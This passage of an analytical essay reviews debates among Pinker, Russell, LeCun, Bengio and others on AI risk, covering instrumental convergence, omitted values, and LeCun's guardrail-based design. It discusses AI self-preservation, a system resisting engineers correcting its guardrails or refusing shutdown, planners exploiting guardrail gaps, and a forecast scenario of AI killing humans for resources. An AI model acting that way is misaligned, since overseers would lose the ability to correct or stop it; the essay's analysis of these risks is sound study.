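Pinker's two answers are therefore hard to combine. He dismisses the first fear by saying that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". But his answer to the second requires an intelligent machine to have some regard for human welfare, and if goals are extraneous to intelligence, that regard has to come from something other than its intelligence.

The essay does suggest another source, the people who build the machine. Pinker points out that rich societies became obsessed with safety during the twentieth century, and that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95% from their peaks. He thinks it odd to assume that engineers will suddenly abandon this concern and give untested machines control of the physical world. This is his best argument, and it is about Alignment Difficulty, the premise that safe systems are much harder to build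 than unsafe ones that look attractive. Its weakness is that, by his own account, the improvement came from "feedback from accident statistics". Engineers made cars safer over decades in which a great many people died in them, and no single crash could stop engineers from continuing to learn.

### Torres's critique and Pinker's reply

In January 2019 the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, attacked *Enlightenment Now* in the online magazine Salon. The most damaging discovery in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019) is that Pinker had listed Stuart Russell among the AI experts who are "publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Russell is one of the best-known people warning of such a catastrophe, and he confirmed to Torres by email that the description was incorrect. Torres also quotes Pinker's remark that he knew of no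 projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, although there were at least 45, including one at Harvard.

Torres is much weaker on the argument itself, writing that Pinker "seriously misunderstands" it and then mostly reporting that various scholars agree and that some compare Pinker's view to climate denial. Torres explains that experts worry about losing control of very capable algorithms, not about a robot uprising, but gives no reason why anyone would lose control. A reader who agreed with Pinker would learn that he had been careless with sources but would not encounter the orthogonality or instrumental convergence thesis.

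Pinker made much the same complaint in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his website, Why Evolution Is True. He said that Torres had offered no defense against his arguments, "just appeals to the authority" of people who agreed with Torres. He was less convincing about Russell. He pointed out that Russell had also written that there were reasons for optimism and had listed five ways of managing the risks, but Russell could do both without doubting that the risks were real.

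In the same email, Pinker accused Russell of a "two-step" he considers common among people who spread fear of AI. He said they imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it must have them. He wrote that nobody would build a machine with the sole aim of making paper clips, and that even his Cuisinart food processor has a safety guard.

The two-step fairly describes some popular accounts. It would be a flaw in them if everyone already knew how to build the safeguard. The guard on a food processor works partly because the machine gains nothing by removing it. MIRI had difficulty with the off switch because, for a machine that maximizes a score, tampering with the switch may raise the score, or maintaining the switch may do nothing for it.

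In his final comment on the paper clip machine, Pinker said that a system built for only one purpose would be artificial but "not in the least bit" intelligent. If such a machine could outwit people in pursuit of its goal, it would be just as dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

### The phone and the bee

In June 2020 Pinker and Russell discussed these issues for nearly two hours on a podcast. In the transcript, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), Pinker answers both theses directly, which he had not done in the essay.

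Pinker and Russell began by agreeing. Russell observed that thinkers since Aristotle have treated reasoning as choosing the means to ends already given, and that this approach carried over into economics, statistics and AI. Pinker said that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions", and credited the point to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions. He later called the orthogonality thesis "a fancy-schmancy way of referring to Hume's distinction".

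Hume's claim is close enough to Bostrom's, though the two differ. Hume's concerns what reason can do, while Bostrom's concerns which combinations of skill and goals are possible, and it could be true even if Hume was wrong and some goals are irrational. But Pinker clearly accepts orthogonality and, like LeCun and Zador, finds it reassuring.

Pinker suggested one route from reason to morality. He argued that anyone who wants to persuade others, or whose interests depend on how others treat him, can't credibly claim that only his own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". This may well explain some moral progress, but it offers less protection against a machine powerful enough not to depend on how we treat it. Even a machine that did need to persuade us would only have to produce impartial arguments, without having to act on them.

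Russell then asked why an agent would ever agree to have its objectives changed, since it can expect to fail at its current ones afterward. Bostrom gives the same reason for expecting agents to guard their goals, so the question leads directly to instrumental convergence. Pinker said "Indeed" and suspected that they would come back to goals when they discussed risk. They did, but neither man returned to this question.

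Pinker then turned to self-preservation. As he stated the argument, any intelligent system must protect itself "at all costs", because it can't achieve a goal if it doesn't exist. He called this fallacious and gave two counterexamples. His iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it into a toilet or lets the battery run down. A honeybee that stings someone dies when its barbed stinger tears loose, because evolution programmed it to maximize its colony's survival, not its own.

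The bee is enough to refute the claim that every intelligent or complex system must maximize its own survival. Pinker had some basis for framing the claim this way, since Russell's remarks in Vanity Fair had been almost as sweeping. But "at all costs" goes further than Russell did, because his robot protects itself so that it can fetch the coffee. Each example also needs to be tested against Bostrom's claim that survival helps with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.

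The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead, understands what threatens it and can act to avoid the threat. A phone doesn't plan ahead, doesn't know what a toilet is and couldn't climb out of one, so it isn't a counterexample. When an iPhone's battery runs low, the phone does show a warning and offer a low-power mode. Apple's engineers added this feature because a dead phone can't do anything its owner wants, which is the reasoning behind Goal Realization, the lowest rung on Thorstad's ladder. As Pinker would say, they had to build it in because a phone can't work out that reasoning for itself.

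The bee is a better example because it behaves as if it had a goal. Suppose that a worker's remaining life is worth 1 to the colony, and that stinging a honey thief prevents a loss of 3. The colony then benefits from the sting even though the bee dies. But if a bird swoops at the same worker while it is collecting nectar, the colony would lose 1 and gain nothing from its death, so the bee should dodge. A creature devoted entirely to its colony would therefore usually protect itself, except when its death served the colony better. Bostrom's thesis predicts this pattern for agents that plan, and he allowed for such exceptions. The bee doesn't plan, so it can't confirm the prediction either.

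A willingness to die is not much comfort to others either. The bee gives up its life to attack somebody who threatens its goal. A machine that placed no value on its own survival but a great deal on some task could likewise attack people who interfered with the task.

Pinker's remark about the phone contains a better argument than either example. He imagined a phone programmed to whine and cry like a child as its power ran down, and said, "We wouldn't buy one." Customers reject products that annoy them, so companies have a reason to remove any self-preservation that people notice and dislike. But people buy robot vacuum cleaners that drive back to their chargers, because the machines need power to clean. The market therefore favors convenient forms of self-preservation. It can discourage inconvenient forms only if customers or developers can detect them before the machine is too powerful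 to remove.

Russell never answered Pinker's examples of the phone and the bee. He next spoke at length about whether superhuman intelligence is possible, and when he later cited Omohundro, he was discussing resources. This was a missed opportunity, because Pinker had made a definite argument that Russell could have answered briefly.

### One goal or many

Pinker also repeated his charge of self-refutation. He said that even stupid artifacts serve several goals. A car has to get from A to B, but engineers also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He argued that avoiding idiotic side effects is part of intelligence, not an extra safeguard. Russell answered that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a system always behaves as we would wish. Under that definition there is no problem, Russell said, but we still have to find out how to build such a system.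 Pinker then agreed that a powerful optimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but insisted it would also be "self-evidently unintelligent".

Russell's main reply was that the number of goals makes no difference. A system with several goals needs some way to choose when they conflict, and a consistent way of choosing amounts to a single ranking of possible futures. That ranking still has to match ours. A designer could list a thousand things that people care about and still miss a million others. Nobody would think to list the color of the sky, he said, but plenty of people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimizer will typically push the things missing from the list to extreme values, because doing so lets it improve the things on the list.

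Suppose, for example, a machine controls 10 units of land. It scores points for x, the land it covers with solar panels, and people also care about y, the land left as parks. The two can't add up to more than 10. Suppose also that people want some of each, so we can measure their satisfaction as x times y.

| Land for panels (x) | Land for parks (y) | Machine's score (x) | People's satisfaction (x × y) |
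|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The machine's best plan is to cover everything, including parks. Destroying parks isn't its goal, but they take up land that could earn points. The harm also grows with the machine's ability. A weak version that converted only one unit of parkland would do people almost no harm, so a trial of that version would be reassuring.

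Adding goals, as Pinker recommends, helps only if parks are among them. A machine that also scores points for roads, farms and many other uses of land will still leave nothing for parks. Even listing parks may not be enough, because the designer also has to get the trade-off right. Suppose the score is x + 0.9y, where x is the land covered by panels and y is the land kept as parks. Parks then have nearly as much weight as panels, but the best plan is still to cover everything with panels, because each unit of land moved from parks to panels gains 1 point and loses only 0.9.

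Russell said this happens "under fairly general algebraic conditions", but that phrase leaves out some real limits. If panels could go only on roofs, the machine would gain nothing by touching the parks. If its goal were just 6 units of panels, it could leave the other 4 alone. The color of the sky would change only if changing it helped with something on the list. The argument holds only for a machine that keeps pursuing more of something and competes with people for the means of getting it. Instrumental convergence gives reason to expect the competition, since land, energy and materials are useful for so many purposes. Whether the machine keeps pursuing more depends on how developers design and train it.

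Pinker replied that "the scare stories all involve systems that are given a single goal". That was true of at least the stories they had discussed, but Russell had already explained that his point did not depend on there being only one goal, and he twice called the distinction between one goal and several a red herring. Pinker never said what was wrong with the reasoning about omitted values.

Pinker's own example of the car illustrates omitted values. Catalytic converters became standard on American cars only in the mid-1970s, after manufacturers had spent several decades optimizing for speed, comfort and price while exhaust fumes polluted the air. Clean air was the y that nobody had included. Pinker could answer that people noticed the omission and corrected it, and that they will do the same with AI. This is LeCun's policy of repair, and it works for cars because a car can't resist being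 modified.

Something similar happened when Russell returned to his example of the fossil fuel industry. Following the computer scientist Danny Hillis, he now described it as a kind of superintelligent machine that had outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. This is more plausible than treating the industry as a superintelligence. But damage that nobody has to pay for is what Russell meant by a value missing from the objective, so Pinker's explanation supports the claim about omitted values without requiring a superintelligence.

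### Testing before deployment

Russell challenged Pinker to write out the correct objective, if it was so easy, and let people like Bostrom look for flaws. Pinker didn't take up the challenge. He had already said that engineers should "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control of anything, and he now recommended building tools for specific problems rather than general-purpose systems that pursue goals.

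Russell thought testing would help less than Pinker expected. He gave the example of Intel's Pentium chip, which got some arithmetic wrong even though Intel had tested it on billions of examples before shipping it. (Russell remembered the fault as one in multiplication, but it was in division.) A chip only has to give the right output for each input, but to test a powerful AI system, engineers would have to simulate how the world would respond to it, including all the ways it might use the world to reach its objective. Neither man mentioned that a system that understood its situation might behave well because it was being tested.

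Building AI tools for specific tasks is a more serious proposal, and it would avoid much of the danger. Acquiring land, for example, would do little to help a program translate. In 2020 it was unclear whether companies would stop at such tools, and they have since put enormous effort into agents that can take on almost any task.

Pinker also argued that the world is too complicated for us to foresee everything a machine might do, or for the machine to foresee everything we might do. He concluded that this complexity, which makes a machine hard to test, also makes it unlikely to be superintelligent in the way the scenarios require. Russell partly agreed, and called the idea that a machine could predict a person's words a century ahead "complete nonsense." But complexity limits people's foresight too, and a machine doesn't need perfect foresight to get its way, only better foresight than the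 people opposing it. Russell pointed out that very simple algorithms on social media already influence what billions of people read.

### Straw men on both sides

Russell accused Pinker of "putting up one straw man after another". He said Bostrom never thought paper clips were a likely way for humanity to end. Bostrom's paper clip example is a thought experiment about what happens when a very capable optimizer has the wrong goal. Russell also said he knew of no serious thinker in the field who believed the problem was a will to dominate.

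Pinker replied that he had been careful to avoid straw men. His example of a machine that gives people tumors in order to find a cure for cancer came from Russell's own book, *Human Compatible*. This defense is good but limited. Russell acknowledged the example as his, but Pinker treated it as a prediction about what engineers might do, while Russell had used it as a counterexample to show what an attractive goal leaves out when someone suggests that a machine could safely pursue it. Russell compared this to the philosopher G. E. Moore's objections to the idea that good actions are those that maximize pleasure, which nobody reads as warnings against an actual plan.

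The charge about domination is harder to settle. Pinker named nobody who held this view, so as a reply to Russell or Bostrom it would be a straw man. But he didn't attribute the view to Russell. He described it as one of two kinds of scenario, called the other "more common", and then took up the subgoal argument separately. In this he was more careful than Andreessen was in his essay. He was also right that Russell's analogies invited the confusion. Russell had remarked that chimpanzees "don't have much of a chance against the humans", and had compared people facing AI to the Iraqi army facing the Americans in the first Gulf War. As Pinker said, such comparisons assume that a smarter system will be competing with us. They don't explain why it might compete with us, though instrumental convergence could.

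Russell did not always report others' words accurately either. In the debate, he recounted his 2019 exchange with LeCun about clicks and said LeCun had admitted that Facebook dropped the measure "because it was the incorrect objective", but in the original thread Russell had given that answer himself.

### What each man conceded

Russell's forecast was surprisingly close to Pinker's. He did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, and expected that we would severely restrict further development if we couldn't solve the problem. He did not think superintelligence was imminent, and guessed that it would arrive by the end of the century. He also admitted that his own proposal, a machine that is unsure what people want, has an unsolved flaw. The machine might satisfy us by changing what we want, and nobody knows which changes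 would be acceptable.

Pinker endorsed engineering's safety mindset and conceded that he may have "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". He called one of Russell's examples an excellent argument against building an all-powerful machine to maximize happiness, though he doubted that anyone needed the warning. In his closing statement, he said that most of his assessment of AI agreed with Russell's.

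Pinker and Russell were optimistic for different reasons. Pinker thought engineers would avoid the absurd designs without being warned, while Russell thought people would avoid them because somebody had pointed out how they fail, as nuclear engineers do when they ask what happens if molten sodium meets water. By Russell's reasoning, the discussion that Pinker considered a waste of talent is part of why the danger may never materialize.

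Pinker's argument about wasted talent is independent of both theses. He objected to the reasoning that since extinction would be almost infinitely bad, even a minute chance of it justifies any expense. By this logic, he said, we should also prepare for the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on minute probabilities, but Carlsmith's estimates were far higher. Russell answered that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding toxic gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether this was a good idea.

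### The exchange with Aaronson

Two years later Pinker debated AI with Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, which Aaronson (2022) published on his blog, began with the question of whether larger language models would lead to general intelligence. Pinker argued that "general intelligence" is a meaningless concept. He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected better and better gadgets, but no superintelligence and no existential threat.

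Instead of a definition, Aaronson offered a thought experiment about a computer simulation of Einstein's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. If equally fast copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself joined it, the group would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth. Aaronson argued that whether anyone can build such minds, whatever we call them, is a question for engineers, not philosophers.

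Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's views on quantum physics and his call for a world government. He also argued that speed helps little in searching an exponentially large space of theories. If each theory is a series of yes-or-no choices, every extra choice doubles the number of theories, so a blind search that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten extra choices. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would not search blindly, because it would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts even before it was sped up. Pinker's stronger point was that experiments would still take just as long, so making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster.

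This dispute is about how powerful AI could become, so it bears on Carlsmith's Possibility and Disempowerment premises, but it neither supports nor weakens either thesis. Pinker's definition of intelligence, however, weakens his earlier objection to the paper clip machine. He wrote that a goal is "neither intelligent or unintelligent", and that a basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that is trying to lose. By this standard, a machine that was superb at making paper clips would be intelligent, even if we found its goal foolish. He added that "a goal" is shorthand for several goals that trade off against one another. That makes a machine with only one goal an unusual case, but it doesn't show whether the goals of a machine with several would include ours.

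At the end of the exchange, Pinker applied all this to AI safety. He warned against imagining that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", and complained of theorists who give a future AI some "preposterously generic single goal" such as curing cancer and then worry about the results. By then Russell had told him that serious researchers don't assume a lust for domination, and that the number of goals was irrelevant. Pinker wasn't misrepresenting Aaronson, who had raised neither argument. But he repeated to a new audience a description of the safety debate that Russell had already corrected, without mentioning the correction or saying why he rejected it.

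### Pinker in 2026

In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) apologized for any offense he had given but stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser that consumes our bodies". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth but called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

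Pinker still led with the paper clips, even though Russell had told him they were never meant as a forecast. His next essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which Quillette published on November 23, opens with a much better target, the forecast *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because the remaining humans are "too much of an impediment". Pinker adds that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

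This shows that Pinker is right that some people seriously expect extinction. But his 2019 objection does not apply to this scenario. The machine does not misunderstand anybody, and the people in the story have not simply forgotten about safety, since they believe they have solved alignment. The machine kills people because they are in the way of its factories, not out of a lust for domination. Much like Russell's argument, the story combines a hidden wrong goal with a need for resources.

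None of this makes the story probable. Neither thesis implies a date, or that a machine would find killing everyone easier than working around them. Pinker fairly notes that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away, though he also reports that the median estimates were somewhat later.

Four days after the essay appeared, Pinker was a guest on Michael Shermer's podcast. In the description of the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) asks whether greater intelligence comes with "a desire for power". Bostrom could answer no as readily as Pinker, because he expects machines to seek power only when it helps them get something else.

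## Yann LeCun's later answer: explicit objectives with guardrails

Pinker's answer changed little after 2019, but LeCun's became much more specific. On Facebook he had said that engineers would add safeguard terms to a machine's objective, without explaining how the machine would use them. He has since proposed a design called objective-driven AI, which is now central to his case that people will stay in control. The design relies on guardrails, constraints that engineers build into a system to rule out harmful actions whatever its task.

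LeCun has also left Meta. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in *Daedalus*. In the interview, he says that machines will eventually match human intelligence in every domain, so he isn't counting on AI to stay weak. He also says that "we will still be their boss", because people use these tools to help themselves. That gives people a reason to want to stay in charge, and he tries to show with his design that they could.

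### How the design works

LeCun set out the design in the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). The system chooses what to do in five steps:

1. It turns what its sensors detect into a summary of the current state of the world.
2. A world model predicts how that state would change if the system took a particular series of actions.
3. A task cost measures how far the predicted result is from the goal that people set.
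4. Guardrail costs, which LeCun calls "immutable", penalize anything unsafe in the predicted states, along the way as well as at the end.
5. The system searches for the series of actions with the lowest total cost.

Engineers already control machines this way when they have equations that predict the machines' behavior, and call it model predictive control. LeCun wants the system to learn its world model, mostly from video, and to plan at several levels. For a trip from New York to Paris, for example, the system would plan to go to the airport at a high level and work out how to get a taxi at a lower one, with guardrails at both.

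Suppose a robot fetching coffee meets a woman on the stairs. Its task penalty is 1 for each minute of delay and 10 for bringing no coffee, and a guardrail adds 100 for knocking someone over.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push past her | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait two minutes for her to pass | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Give up | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot waits, even if nobody ever trained it to deal with people on stairs.

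Simple versions of this planning already work. *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes from a February meeting in Montreal, describes a robot arm whose world model was trained on more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. The arm simulates actions in the model and picks those whose predicted result best matches a picture of the goal. It gets to within about 4 centimeters of the right position. But its objective only measures how far the predicted result is from the picture, and a picture can't express a rule like "don't harm anyone".

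### Why LeCun thinks the guardrails would hold

LeCun agrees that large language models are hard to control. Developers make these models safer mainly by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good behavior. At the Montreal workshop, he argued that some prompt will always get around such training. He says nobody can circumvent the guardrails in his own design because they are part of every search, and he calls the system "safe by construction".

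An advantage of this design is that the search adds the guardrail costs to every plan, even when a persuasive user request changes the task cost. If engineers write the costs by hand, the design also avoids goal misgeneralization, because the system minimizes those costs instead of a goal it picked up in training. Turner's warning that a reward used in training doesn't determine what a system pursues would then have much less force.

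The system would also have little reason to remove its guardrails. If the coffee robot considers deleting the guardrail and then pushing past the woman, it scores that plan with its current guardrail, so the plan still gets a penalty of 100. Bostrom expects agents to protect their goals for the same reason, and here that tendency helps keep people safe.

### What the design concedes

LeCun wants to build the kind of system Carlsmith worries about, a capable one that understands the world and plans toward goals. An objective-driven system evaluates its objective every time it plans, unlike the trained systems LeCun described on Facebook, so it is much closer to Russell's coffee robot than they are. If staying switched on would lower the total cost, a good enough search will find a plan that keeps the system on.

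LeCun therefore accepts Goal Realization and denies Alignment Difficulty. He thinks engineers can write guardrails good enough that a seriously harmful plan won't have the lowest cost. This answer depends on the guardrails being right, but it addresses instrumental convergence directly, which his argument from evolution never did. He still makes the older argument too. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he repeated that a desire to dominate "has to be hardwired" and again cited orangutans, although his new answer doesn't need that claim.

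### How a guardrail could fail

If the penalty is large enough, the system won't choose a plan that it predicts will break a guardrail. That is the sense in which nobody can circumvent the guardrails. But a plan can do harm that the system doesn't predict or doesn't count as harm. The coffee robot might also consider these plans, each of which it scores at 0 and therefore prefers to waiting:

| Plan | Why the robot sees no harm | What happens |
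|---|---|---|
| Unplug a medicine freezer to power the coffee machine | No guardrail covers freezers | The medicine spoils |
| Squeeze past the woman | The world model underestimates how slippery the stairs are | She falls |
| Startle her so that she moves aside | The robot learned its guardrail from examples that included nothing similar | She falls |

The freezer is a harm nobody listed, and Bengio doubts that anyone could list them all. In an April 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that defining harm with a mathematical formula is "essentially impossible" where people and society are involved. He was discussing researchers who want formal proofs of safety, but engineers who write guardrails by hand have much the same problem.

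The alternative is for the system to learn its guardrails from examples. LeCun lists learning the costs among the unsolved problems, and suggests giving a low cost to behavior the system has observed. But people often lie and cut corners, so a system that learned its costs from their behavior might give a low cost to both. LeCun makes a similar criticism of language models, that they imitate people.

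A learned guardrail will also make mistakes, and a search for the plan that scores best on the objective tends to find them. The formula LeCun uses against language models shows why. If each word has a probability e of making an answer wrong, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Similarly, a guardrail that wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000 has a 99% chance of catching all of 10 harmful plans, but only a 37% chance of catching all of 1,000. If one gets through and scores better than the safe plans, the system will choose it.

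Both calculations assume that errors are independent and never corrected. These assumptions were too pessimistic for language models, which can often catch their own mistakes, and they may be too pessimistic for guardrails. Even so, a better planner is harder for the same guardrail to constrain. Bengio similarly argues that an AI agent much smarter than a separately trained guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training.

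Errors in the world model are harder to fix by improving the guardrail, because the guardrail only evaluates what the model predicts. Another speaker in Montreal, who trains robots inside a world model that generates video, reported that the model sometimes predicted friction, force and sliding incorrectly. LeCun rejects video generation as a way to build world models, so these errors are only indirect evidence about his design.

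His own approach carries a different risk. He wants the model to discard details it can't predict, just as the gas laws predict pressure without tracking individual molecules. This makes prediction much easier, but a guardrail can penalize only what the model keeps. If the model has discarded the signs that the woman on the stairs is unsteady, no guardrail can use them.

LeCun knows that world models will be inaccurate, and his list of unsolved problems includes "preventing bad plans in uncertain parts of the space". A system could estimate how reliable each prediction is and avoid plans whose results it can't foresee. But he also wants AI to be curious. He told Manyika that when the result of an action is uncertain, you should "take the action, observe the result", and correct your model. This is fine for a baby dropping toys from a high chair, which was his example, but not for a system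 that runs a power grid. Such a system would need a guardrail on its curiosity that works in the situations it understands least.

### Correcting the guardrails

LeCun doesn't expect engineers to get the guardrails right the first time. When Fridman asked about unintended consequences, LeCun said there would be some, and that no mathematical proof would guarantee safety. He expects engineers to correct guardrails when they turn out to be wrong. He compared this to the development of the turbojet, which engineers made extremely reliable over decades without discovering any general principle of turbojet safety. He called it "ridiculous" to think that we will die if we get a guardrail slightly wrong.

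That is a good answer to anyone who thinks every small error would be fatal, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on that claim. LeCun also expects AI as smart as a cat to come well before AI as smart as a person, which would give engineers time to practice. But a system that considers 10 harmful plans will probably miss a gap in its guardrails that a system considering 1,000 would find, so success with the first is limited evidence that the guardrails would hold for the second.

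In his slides, LeCun also compares designing objectives to making laws, which already govern people and "superhuman entities", presumably companies. The comparison is apt but not very reassuring. A good tax lawyer looks for the arrangement that costs a client least without breaking any rule, and the legislature may take years to close the loophole. It can close it because companies, even with clever lawyers, can't usually stop it from changing the law.

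An objective-driven system might try to prevent engineers from correcting a faulty guardrail, since its reason to keep a good guardrail applies equally to a faulty one. For example, if engineers want to stop a robot from squeezing past people on stairs, the robot can predict that the change would make it wait more, which is worse under its current objectives.

LeCun's solution is presumably the guardrail he described to Fridman as "obey humans". He immediately added another, that the system should not obey people if this would hurt others, "within limits". If engineers ordered the system running a power grid to shut down so that they could repair a faulty guardrail, and it predicted that a hospital would lose power, this exception would give it a reason to refuse. Whether it refused would depend on what "within limits" means. Fridman said he had heard these rules before, and LeCun replied,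 "Yes, maybe in a book." They were evidently thinking of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, many of which are about how such rules go wrong.

### The 2026 dispute with Bengio

While LeCun wants to give AI explicit goals, Bengio has tried to separate intelligence from goals. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, he presented "Scientist AI", which Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes as systems that understand and predict the world "without having goals or intentions".

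The blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces a post in which LeCun attacked Bengio's proposal. According to LeCun, Bengio thinks that AI should make predictions without any goal, modeled on an idealized human scientist. LeCun disagreed "with the whole premise" because he doubted that a system could do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but said this is because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He recommended AI that can only pursue the goals we give it within its guardrails, which he called the "exact opposite" of Bengio's plan.

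Bengio and his colleagues set out their proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). As he explained it to 80,000 Hours, training begins with much the same text that language models use, but most of it is labeled as something a person said. A smaller set of statements, such as proven theorems, is labeled as fact. If someone wrote that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why a person might write this and separately estimate the probability that it is true. People can then ask the system what is true, whereas an ordinary language model is trained to produce what a person would say.

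The system Bengio proposes has a training objective, which is to find good explanations of the data, but it is supposed to have no goal for the state of the world. LeCun's claim that useful systems need objectives is plausible for training objectives but false for goals about the world. A weather model, for example, is useful without having a goal of changing the weather.

Keeping a predictor free of such goals takes some care, because predictions can affect what happens. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. If it predicts that the bank will survive, that may also come true. A system rewarded when its predictions came true could learn to steer events. Bengio and his colleagues therefore propose a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world.

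LeCun described this predictor fairly accurately, and Bengio had encouraged his reading. According to the summary of a talk by Bengio (2025), *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the program aims to "completely disentangle goals from world understanding". But LeCun treated the predictor as the whole proposal. In January, Bengio had told Fortune (2026) that he was confident people could build AI without "hidden goals, hidden agendas", which is a narrower aim than AI without any goals. At the Montreal workshop on February 5, he said people could build agents on top of the predictor, with humans controlling the agents' goals. LeCun gave the next talk, so he may well have heard this.

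Bengio accepted some of the blame in April, when he told 80,000 Hours that the way he had communicated the idea "could have been better". He said he had emphasized predictors without goals, but he also planned to build agents from them. He wants to rule out an AI doing harm of its own accord because of implicit or uncontrolled goals. His agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose what to do based on those estimates.

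This is surprisingly close to LeCun's design:

| | LeCun's objective-driven AI | Bengio's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What predicts the results of actions | A world model, trained mostly on video | A predictor trained to explain text and other data |
| How people set the task | A task cost | A goal stated in ordinary language |
| How the system checks for harm | Guardrail costs on predicted states | An estimated probability of harm |
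| What happens when it is unsure | Still to be solved | It rejects the action |

LeCun and Bengio would both let AI pursue goals that people choose, subject to a safety check, and they differ mainly over the check. LeCun trusts engineers to write the right guardrails and improve them. Bengio would rely on what the predictor has learned about what people mean by "harm", and have it hold back when the meaning is unclear. He says he can prove that, under certain training conditions, the chance of his system pursuing a harmful goal of its own is vanishingly small. But he expects early versions to fall short of those conditions, and nobody has yet trained a full-scale version, so his plan needs testing as much as LeCun's does.

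LeCun and Bengio also disagree about why language models are unsafe. LeCun's explanation is that the models only imitate people, which fits the first stage of training. Bengio agrees that imitation can pass on human self-preservation. But companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that people like or for completing tasks, and Bengio thinks this can give the model goals that nobody intended. LeCun's statement that language models have no objectives leaves out this later training.

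His view of language models also weakens an argument he made in 2019, when he asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build a car without brakes. By his own account, companies have now built their main AI products on intrinsically unsafe technology, and sell them because they are useful. He can still say that language models will never be capable enough to threaten humanity. In April 2026 he told an audience that "AI sucks" and that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But two years earlier his slides had described these models as bad at reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools, and agents built on them now do all four well. If he has underestimated them again, guardrails that exist only in a different kind of AI won't make language models safe.

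## Objections to orthogonality and to its relevance for real systems

LeCun and Pinker both accept orthogonality and find it reassuring. Other skeptics reject the thesis, or say that we can learn little about the systems people will build from a claim about possible minds. Melanie Mitchell has argued for years that intelligence can't be separated so easily from goals.

Mitchell (2019) answered Russell's new book *Human Compatible* in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Salt Lake Tribune. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate system that is told to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels and decides to get rid of people. Mitchell thinks this machine's traits don't fit together. It is meant to surpass every human in general wisdom and social skills while keeping the speed and programmability of a computer, yet it lacks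 the common sense to see that nobody wanted that solution.

Melanie Mitchell describes human intelligence as "a strongly integrated system" that we can't easily separate from emotions, desires and a sense of self. She expects a generally intelligent machine to be similar. Its objectives would develop along with its other qualities as it lived in human society, and its common sense, values and social judgment would temper how it pursued them. She suspects that even our irrational biases are part of what makes us generally intelligent. She also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast. He answered "perhaps not", since people can't use the speed of their own neurons to add up a grocery bill.

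Early language models partly supported Hofstadter's view, because they got long multiplications wrong while running on hardware that did trillions of calculations a second. But developers then let the models use calculators and write code, so they now combine flexible language with a computer's speed reasonably well. Mitchell's forecast that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries" also looks much too long today. Neither point affects her main claim, which is about goals.

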